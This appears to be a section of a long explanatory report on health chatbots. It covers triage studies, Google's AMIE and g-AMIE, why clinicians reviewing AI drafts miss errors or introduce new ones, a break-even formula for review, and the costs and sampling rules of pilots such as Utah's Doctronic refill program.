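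The researchers found no simple pattern in when the message appeared. In one of the other scenarios, it appeared more often when there were laboratory results. It never appeared for a sleep-deprived new parent who had identified a method. Across all seven scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 answers, or 18%. The advice was often better. In the two clear-cut psychiatric scenarios, one involving suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in only one of 64 answers. But someone in a crisis may need a phone number that night more than an appointment in two days, and a safety feature that appears unpredictably is hard to rely on.

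Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, ran a much broader test, with 112 written cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), but still recommended an assessment within 48 hours in all 23. Of all their mistakes, 97% overstated the urgency. Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot, paid for the clinicians who rated the cases and employs two of the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute funded the rest of the study.

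The messages made the chatbots' task easier because each contained every fact needed to judge the case. They were typically more than 500 words long, far more than most people in distress would write. The missed emergencies resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly but recommended slower care because the person had no active plan for suicide or was not currently violent. They also gave no warning that they might be wrong. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the chatbots rated nearly all their answers "high", including all 23 missed emergencies.

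Overstating urgency also causes problems. The chatbots gave the right level of urgency for only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. A person told that every bad week is urgent may end up in a crowded emergency department, or may stop believing the advice. The right level of urgency is also less certain in psychiatry, where two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

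### Chatbots that conduct the interview

If patients leave out important facts, one remedy is a chatbot that interviews them as a doctor would. Google designed AMIE to do this. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, asks questions to fill the gaps, and summarises what it has gathered so that the patient can correct it before receiving an assessment.

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients talked to it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched under the stop rules described earlier and never had to use them. Eight weeks later, three physicians used medical records to establish what had been wrong with the 98 patients who had kept their appointments.

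AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. The final diagnosis was on the list for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), in the top three for 75%, and first for 56%. The 56% figure is the most relevant for patients on their own. A doctor can work down a list of seven and rule things out with an examination or a blood test, but the Oxford participants chose badly from a list of about two.

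Physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the treatment plans were safe and appropriate. This is impressive because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript. However, the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. That could matter a good deal to someone without a doctor, since she may not carry out an impractical plan.

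AMIE obtained most of the information it needed. The physicians who graded its conversations found an inadequate medical history in only two of the 98, and an inadequate medication history in one. Two other patients revealed while talking to AMIE that they wanted help with something other than the complaint on their appointment record. The study excluded them because one concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, but a single-message test would probably have missed these concerns.

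However, when AMIE eventually got the diagnosis right, it had usually been on the right track from the first exchange. When it got the diagnosis wrong, its confidence rose with further exchanges even though its list of possible diagnoses didn't improve. Doctors make this mistake too, and call it premature closure. An interviewer that had accepted the sofa as the cause of the woman's back pain might ask her ten more questions without reconsidering the cause.

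The supervising physicians also made two comments that a patient using the chatbot alone would not have received. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. None of these counted as a stop, so the figure of zero stops slightly understates how much the physicians contributed.

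No patient in the study relied on AMIE alone, because they all had a physician's debriefing and an appointment within days, and none saw AMIE's full treatment plans. The study excluded emergencies, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise one. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls real-world triage the litmus test for these products and thinks human clinicians are currently better at it. Patients also had to speak English, have a single main complaint, and own a laptop or desktop computer, requirements that exclude many of the people with the least access to care.

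The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how the same patients would have done with an ordinary chatbot, a questionnaire or no preparation. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed. Google's parent company funded the work and employs many of the researchers. AMIE's interviews seem to gather much of the patient information that chatbots lacked in the Oxford trial. Finding out whether they also improve what patients do next would take a trial in which patients act on the advice.

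### Harm and benefit outside the tests

All these studies assess advice or decisions rather than patients' health. Evidence about patients' health comes mainly from individual cases and patients' own accounts, such as the polls in which people said that AI had led them to skip a visit or avoid an unnecessary test.

Bean and colleagues say that stories of patients successfully diagnosing themselves with chatbots are now common, and cite a news report about a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain before ChatGPT suggested the cause. Chatbots may also do a lot of good that is too ordinary to make the news. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, criticises ChatGPT Health's triage but sees a use for these tools in summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. Mistakes in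 these tasks do less damage because the patient is about to see someone who can correct them.

Doctors in Seattle described the best-known case of harm, a bromide poisoning, in August 2025. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt was bad for him and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced it with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. Bromide, once a common sedative, is toxic when it builds up in the body. The man arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

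A case report like this can establish that something happened and suggest how. The doctors measured an extremely high level of bromide in the man's blood, and he recovered with treatment, so there is little doubt that bromide made him ill. ChatGPT's role is less certain, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for a use other than his.

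The report can't establish how often this happens. One poisoning among the hundreds of millions of people who ask ChatGPT about health is compatible with a very low rate of serious harm, but the rate could also be much higher, since most patients harmed after following a chatbot's advice will not mention it, and doctors rarely publish the cases they do hear about. The report also can't show that the man would have been safe without ChatGPT, because someone determined to remove chloride from his diet might have found bromide through a search engine.

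Hospitals could better estimate how often chatbot advice delays care by asking everyone who arrives late with a serious illness whether a chatbot had advised them to wait. They would also need to ask patients who came in time whether a chatbot had told them to come, so that they count the benefits as well as the harm. OpenAI could learn more, since it holds the conversations and, for users who connect their medical records, some of what happened afterwards.

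## Whether reviewing clinicians catch errors and improve the advice

In experiments, clinicians reviewing a chatbot's drafts have corrected wrong answers but also changed right ones. When Google tested a chatbot designed for this kind of review, physicians' edits made its diagnoses worse about three times as often as they made them better. When other researchers put serious mistakes into AI-drafted messages, at least 65% of the physicians missed each mistake. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with small numbers of doctors, so it is a better guide to how checking fails than to how often it would fail in a clinic.

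### How g-AMIE prepares a case

Google's chatbot g-AMIE is a version of AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all advice to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes three programs that divide the work. All three run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now well out of date.

The first program interviews the patient by text, much as AMIE does. At the end, it explains that a physician will read the transcript.

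A second program, the guardrail agent, reads every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or recommends a treatment, test or other step for that patient, the guardrail agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

The third program writes up the case in the format doctors use for their notes: the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

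The woman with the burning and the sore back would describe her symptoms on Saturday evening and get no advice until a physician had read the case. The physician would have the transcript as well as a summary, so if the summary left out the back pain, she could still find it in the woman's own words, next to the theory about the sofa.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases, half of them involving conditions that physician assistants (PAs) are expected to handle on their own under UK guidance. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had about five years' experience or less, and once with either an NP or a PA. Forty clinicians took part: 20 physicians, 10 NPs, and 10 PAs. They followed the same rules as g-AMIE, so they interviewed the patient by text, gave no advice, and wrote a note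 and a draft message.

Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They were told to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. A separate panel of 19 physicians then rated the original and edited versions.

| Measure | g-AMIE | NPs and PAs | Early-career physicians |
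|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered, out of ten per case | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

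g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures, and the actors preferred talking to it. Reviewing one of its cases took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. The saving would probably be smaller compared with a phone call, because doctors talk faster than they type. The reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

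The comparison with clinicians is less informative than it looks, because none of them had trained for this way of working. Medical schools teach doctors to test possible diagnoses as they ask questions, so interviewing patients without giving advice may have suited the physicians particularly badly. The NPs and PAs also had more experience than the physicians they outscored. In Google's own summary of the work, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn readers not to conclude that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians. The NPs and PAs only interviewed patients and wrote drafts, and physicians did all the checking.

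### What the reviewers' edits changed

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13, and made no difference in the other 43. When the same reviewers edited drafts by clinicians, they generally made the diagnoses better. They knew enough medicine to improve a weak draft, but g-AMIE's drafts had fewer mistakes to fix, so an edit was more likely to make them worse.

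Vedadi and colleagues suggest part of this could be regression towards the mean. Ratings depend partly on luck, so a draft that scores unusually well the first time will tend to score lower the second time, even if the edits did no harm. They also suspect the reviewers and the panel wanted different things from a note. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. This saves the next doctor some reading, but a panel member may see a less well-supported diagnosis.

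Ratings of the diagnosis also don't reflect some of the most useful edits. Reviewers often added an urgent test or told the patient to seek a higher level of care. If a physician changed the woman's message from "wait until Monday" to "go tonight" but left "probable bladder infection" at the top of the list, the physician might have prevented serious harm without improving the diagnosis. Ratings of the treatment plans should reflect changes like this. Edits improved g-AMIE's advice on follow-up but generally made its choice of tests worse. Overall, the panel found no statistically significant improvement in either the diagnoses or the plans.

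AI systems sometimes invent or drop details when they summarise a conversation, but Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers were consistently able to correct these errors. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited its absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Such errors occurred at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the NPs and PAs, and 21% for the early-career physicians. Being able to compare the note with the transcript probably helped the reviewers. They would have had no similar check if the chatbot had failed to ask an important question.

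The panel was harsher about the reviewers' final decisions, approving of only half of them in the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% of those cases, it thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% it thought there was too little information to decide. In the clinicians' cases, it approved of at most 40% of decisions. But these ratings are physicians' opinions of other physicians' edits, and nobody tracked patients' outcomes to check who was right.

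In interviews, reviewers complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. They might do more good with a better system and some training. Vedadi and colleagues, whose study was funded by Google's parent company, describe their results as a lower bound on what such a team could achieve. That is plausible, but the chatbots have improved since then, so reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to make a correct answer worse.

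### Planted errors

The g-AMIE study measured how editing affected mistakes that arose naturally. To measure how often checkers catch a particular mistake, researchers have to plant it, as Biro and colleagues did in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error.

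One draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two errors were more dangerous. One draft missed signs of a possible blood clot, and another gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had the classic symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and between 7 and 9 sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. One physician caught and corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 19 of the 20 said the drafts were helpful and 15 thought they were safe to use.

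This experiment comes closest to the checker's job, because the physicians had a finished message and had to decide whether to send it. With only four errors and 20 physicians, it can't show precisely how often physicians detect errors. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read the replies, which may have made them careless. Still, a checker who caught half of such errors would do considerably better than most of this group.

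*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of what happens when doctors ask an AI for help and its answer is wrong. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

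Physicians who got only normal advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the other group. These averages understate the harm because they include the three cases in which neither group got flawed advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, performance in those cases fell by about twice as much. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

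The physicians in this trial didn't have to look at the AI's answer and could use other sources. A checker has to start from the AI's answer, which might make her easier to mislead, although she also knows that her job is to find fault with it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether doctors do worse with an AI that is sometimes wrong than with no AI.

### AI alone, clinicians alone, and both together

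A clinician's review is worthwhile only if it catches more errors than it introduces. In their JAMA essay, Emanuel and colleagues argued that clinicians will make AI's work worse once AI is consistently better than they are. Several experiments allow a rough test of this claim.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial didn't measure why it helped them so little.

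In a more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used AI did better than physicians with conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the result, the physicians who used AI still did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

The most detailed breakdown comes from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered without help, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

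The same counts are less encouraging when read as a test of doctors checking an AI. The AI's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so accepting it every time would have produced 92 wrong answers. The doctors gave the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases, but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI had been right. This left 128 wrong answers in total, rather than 92.

In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and the AI failed to persuade her. In the other six, she started with the same right answer as the AI and then dropped it. A checker who didn't write down her own answer first might be less attached to her own view and do less harm, but she might also catch fewer than 31 of the errors. The study used a fairly weak AI model, and its multiple-choice questions always included the right answer, which real patients don't provide.

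In the K Health study at Cedars-Sinai, physicians treated real patients, and the AI gave the best advice ten percentage points more often than they did. If the physicians had followed the AI in all 461 visits, patients would have had the best advice in about 46 more of them.

This is the strongest single result for the view that clinicians are a hindrance, but those physicians were not reviewing drafts, so some may have given the AI's advice little attention. A comparison of recommendations also leaves out the visits in which the AI was too unsure to make one, and a clinician might have added most in those visits.

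### Why checkers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-documented reason that reviewing clinicians miss errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, the clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They believed the suggested ratings on their screens came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

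The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but even the experts often followed wrong suggestions. A real product would presumably make fewer errors, but radiologists might also find each one harder to doubt.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. So checkers are misled partly because they see someone else's conclusion before reaching their own, and telling them to distrust computers would not remove that problem.

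Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The g-AMIE reviewers also succeeded at correcting invented details. In both cases, the errors were visible in the text. But *For the record* also warns that people struggle to notice what a note leaves out. The omission in the draft about stomach viruses was similarly hard to notice, since the advice could have been perfectly good for a different child.

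A small British study measured a similar effect in breast screening. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. If a chatbot never asked about fever and its summary doesn't mention one, a checker could easily assume that the patient doesn't have one.

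Workload and boredom make all of this worse. Biro and colleagues think their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Better chatbots would add to the problem by making errors rarer. If a chatbot made a serious error in one of every 200 drafts, a checker who read 240 drafts a day would come across about one such error a day, with no indication of which draft contained it. Nicholson Price's point about rushed clinics applies even more to a review queue, where the operator saves money whenever a checker reads faster.

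A checker can also make the same mistakes as the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes patients safer only if she doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In 44 decisions in the dermatology study, the doctor and the AI both started with a wrong answer, and the doctor never ended up with the right one. If most people, including most clinicians, find a sofa a convincing explanation for a sore back, having a clinician read the woman's conversation may protect her less than it seems to.

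Some faults can't be seen in individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers later checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to notice how poorly the program performed overall. Finding such faults requires comparing the program's output with what happened to patients, and even a very careful checker doesn't do that when she approves a draft.

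### Whether checkers lose their skill

Clinicians who spend their days reviewing AI diagnoses and seldom make their own may also gradually lose the judgement they need to catch errors.

The main evidence comes from four centres in Poland that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced AI assistance. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of those after it.

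A fall of a fifth within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or workload may have changed over the same period. We also don't know whether the decline lasted. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured loss of skill after doctors used AI, so applying this result to a nurse practitioner who reviews chatbot advice is largely guesswork. An operator could reduce the risk by having checkers spend part of each week seeing patients without AI, and could measure any loss of skill by testing them on cases with no AI draft.

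### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is for the checker to form her own opinion before she sees the AI's. She would read the woman's transcript, notice burning and a sore back, and decide that a kidney infection was possible before she saw a draft that recommended waiting until Monday. The doctors in the dermatology study worked in this order. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. Most of the physicians did much worse with the faulty messages, but the tasks were so different that the order may not explain the gap.

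Everett and colleagues compared physicians who used AI for a first opinion with physicians who used it for a second one. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups improved, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that an older remedy, cognitive forcing, in which doctors stop and consider what else could be wrong, did not reduce diagnostic errors when researchers tried it with medical students. Clinicians who form their own opinion before consulting the AI also take nearly as long as they would without it, so operators who hope to save time will be reluctant to require this.

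All the physicians whom Qazi and colleagues misled had completed the 20-hour training course, so it did not fully protect them. The course may still have helped somewhat, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

Showing clinicians the AI's reasons or sources can lead them to accept wrong advice. In the dermatology study, doctors had to say whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, doctors whose own answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did, though these numbers are small. The sources did help when the AI was right, because doctors with a wrong answer were then more than twice as likely to adopt the correct one. *AI Consilium* cites two similar findings. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from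 reducing clinicians' accuracy. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more often, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

This may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with diagnoses. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist can look at it. Sánchez suggests that a fluent written diagnosis is harder to verify, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as working it out from scratch. A chatbot could make a checker's task more like the radiologist's by quoting the patient's words next to each conclusion and listing the important questions it hadn't asked. The list would address only the omissions the chatbot could recognise,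 but testing it would take few resources.

Warnings about doubtful answers have had the most promising result so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial similar to the one in Pakistan, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each case, they saw a score and a green, amber or red light based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

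The true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9, and the trial doesn't show which part of the warning produced it. Researchers had also inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models might spot these more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. When six models from three companies answered the Mount Sinai triage cases in their original format, all the emergencies they under-triaged came from a single asthma case. A light based on models that share a mistake could be green when it should be red, giving a checker another reason to approve the answer.

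How clinicians make corrections also matters. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions from cataract patients. The doctors sometimes wrote the answer from scratch, sometimes edited an AI draft themselves, and sometimes told the AI what to change. Instructing the AI took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Much of the doctors' editing adapted general answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. Studies that count only right and wrong diagnoses don't measure this useful work.

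A final option is for a clinician to make the decision and the AI to check it. The clinician then has to think the case through first, and boredom doesn't weaken the check. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited used this arrangement, and better decisions on paper did not lead to fewer treatment failures. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician decides, which could hide a real benefit from checking, whether by a clinician or an AI. The arrangement also needs a clinician to see every patient first, so it would not help the woman on Saturday evening if she had only a chatbot.

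## When a check removes more errors than it adds, and what it costs

Whether a checker removes more errors than she adds depends on her skill and on how often the chatbot is wrong. The same checker can therefore improve one chatbot's answers and make a more accurate chatbot's answers worse. She also costs money for every answer she reads, including the correct ones.

### The break-even error rate

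Let e be the share of recommendations that contain a harmful error, and d the share of those errors that the checker corrects. When she has finished, e(1 − d) of the recommendations still contain their original error. Let w be the share of sound recommendations that she makes worse. Since 1 − e were sound to begin with, she adds (1 − e)w new errors. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

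Review helps only if this is lower than e. That happens when the errors she corrects, ed, exceed the ones she adds, (1 − e)w. Solving for e gives

e > w / (d + w)

Suppose a checker corrects half of a chatbot's errors but makes 1% of its correct answers wrong. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors. She corrects 25 and adds 9.5, so the error rate falls to 3.45%. If a better chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, she corrects five errors and adds 9.9, so the rate rises to 1.49%. Her checking reduces errors only when the chatbot's error rate is above about 2%.

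If the checker spoiled 0.5% of sound answers instead of 1%, the break-even point, the chatbot error rate at which checking adds as many errors as it removes, would fall to about 1%. It would fall by the same amount if she still spoiled 1% but caught every error. Teaching checkers to leave sound answers alone is probably much easier than teaching them to catch every error.

The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues corrected 33.7% of the AI's errors but gave wrong answers in 10.4% of the cases it had got right. At those rates, their involvement would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and it was wrong 12.5% of the time. The dermatologists were answering questions themselves rather than checking drafts, so real checkers may reduce errors at a lower AI error rate.

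d and w are fixed in the formula, but d will probably fall as chatbots improve and checkers become less vigilant. If the checker in the illustration caught only a quarter of errors, her break-even point would rise to almost 4%.

### Some errors matter more than others

The formula counts a missed kidney infection and an unnecessary trip to urgent care as one error each. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are like the one in the woman's case, where it told someone with a possible kidney infection to wait. In every 1,000 recommendations, the checker corrects five of the chatbot's ten errors and makes about ten of her own, which send healthy people to urgent care. If a missed infection is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, she removes 50 units of harm and adds about ten. Review is then clearly worthwhile, and the chatbot error rate at which it breaks even drops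 to 0.2%.

With the same weights, her checks can also do more harm than good. If a chatbot errs mostly by being too cautious, she could save 25 people a wasted trip but wrongly tell nine or ten sick people to stay at home, which would remove 25 units of harm and add 95. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so whoever runs such a comparison should choose the weights before seeing the results.

In Utah's refill pilot with Doctronic, a rough real example, doctors questioned 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they wanted to see more in these cases, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the request for more information unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two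 doctors thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

So for every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor questioned about 90, and the second would have approved about 60 of those. If the second doctor was always right, the first stopped about 30 bad renewals and held up about 60 good ones. Review was then worthwhile only if the average bad renewal would have done more than twice as much harm as an unnecessary wait. That seems likely for a man whose kidneys are failing on lisinopril, but less likely if the wait leaves a patient without tablets for a week.

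These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, and they leave out any errors that the first doctor missed. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state also reported how serious the disagreements were, and the worst category on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page is "minor-to-moderate risk". This weakens the case for reviewing every refill, although a few months of data can't rule out rare, serious errors.

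### What five minutes costs

If a service makes 1,000 recommendations a day and a checker spends five minutes on each, checking takes about 83 hours a day, the work of about 15 full-time clinicians before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Five minutes may be too little for a new complaint, since Vedadi and colleagues found that a g-AMIE review took more than half as long as a full text consultation.

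The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists average hourly wages of $66.01 for NPs and $122.99 for family physicians. At those rates, checking would cost about $5,500 a day with NPs, or $5.50 per recommendation, and about $10,250 a day with family physicians. At the average for all physicians, $133.30 an hour, it would cost about $11,100 a day. The actual cost would be higher because these wages leave out benefits, overtime and the extra pay for night and weekend shifts, when many people consult chatbots.

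A $5.50 check costs much less than the $39 Doctronic charges for a video visit, but more than its $4 renewal fee, which Medical Economics (2026) says covers verifying the patient's identity and retrieving records. A company that offers a free chatbot would have to pay for checks through subscriptions or advertising, or check far fewer answers.

The cost of each error removed rises steeply near the break-even point. The table uses the illustrative checker who corrects half of all errors and spoils 1% of sound answers, at an NP's average wage:

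| Error rate before review | Error rate after review | Net errors removed per 1,000 | Cost per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.45% | 15.5 | $355 |
| 3% | 2.47% | 5.3 | $1,040 |
| 2% | 1.98% | 0.2 | $27,500 |
| 1% | 1.49% | −4.9 | Review adds errors |

Paying $355 to prevent a harmful error is a bargain if the error is a missed kidney infection, but $27,500 is hard to justify unless the errors are very serious. Since family physicians earn nearly twice as much as NPs, one would need to remove nearly twice as many errors, after subtracting the ones she adds, to be equally good value.

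### What a sample can show

Reading a sample of cases costs much less, but a small sample can miss a serious problem. Suppose reviewers read 250 recommendations and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would produce 250 error-free recommendations about 5% of the time. Reviewers who read only 100 would miss an error rate of 1% about 37% of the time.

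The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the review rules for Doctronic's pilot. It requires review of prescription renewals before release for the first 250 patients, review afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review of a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Press accounts had described 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test. The pilot covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one renewal per drug. Even a perfect result would give almost no evidence of whether the AI handles a particular drug safely.

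Rare cases cause a similar problem for Nolla Health's acne pilot. Holland & Knight reports that to reach the next phase, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stops" (patients who shouldn't receive the drug). But if only five of the first 100 patients were unsuitable, an AI that missed 45% of such patients would have a 5% chance of catching all five. The pilot could test the AI more thoroughly by giving it a few hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

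These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise only half, the chance that they find no errors in 100 cases when the error rate is 1% rises from 37% to 61%. Finding no errors in 250 cases would then be compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4%. Having two clinicians read each case separately would help, and a service could afford this because the sample is small. A sample needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error when the rate is 1%. One NP could read them in 25 hours for about $1,650.

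However, sampling doesn't help patients whose cases nobody reads. If Nolla's app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were unsuitable, a 10% sample would include about one of the ten affected patients, and that patient would already have the prescription. Sampling may be acceptable for acne creams, since HealthDay lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects, but it would be a poor way to protect people who might have a kidney infection.

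### Choosing cases by risk

Clinicians can do more good by reading the cases most likely to contain a serious error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations involve difficult decisions, and 10% of those are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. The overall error rate is 1.45%, which is below the illustrative checker's break-even point, so having her review everything would raise it to 1.71%. If she reviewed only the 100 difficult ones, the rate would fall to 1.04%, and she would need about eight hours instead of 83.

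Doctronic's agreement uses this approach. The AI must send a case to a doctor if the dose in pharmacy records differs from the dose on the patient's bottle, if other information conflicts, or if the case is too complex. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

If doctors reviewed only the 28% of cases that the AI referred to them, at five minutes each, 1,000 requests would take about 23 hours instead of 83. But some of those referrals were unnecessary, and both reviewing doctors wanted more information in about 3% of the renewals that the AI recommended. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. This would save doctors' time but might let more bad renewals through. The state's AI office wrote in the pilot's data sheet, which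 TechTarget quotes, that it was not in a hurry to make the system less cautious.

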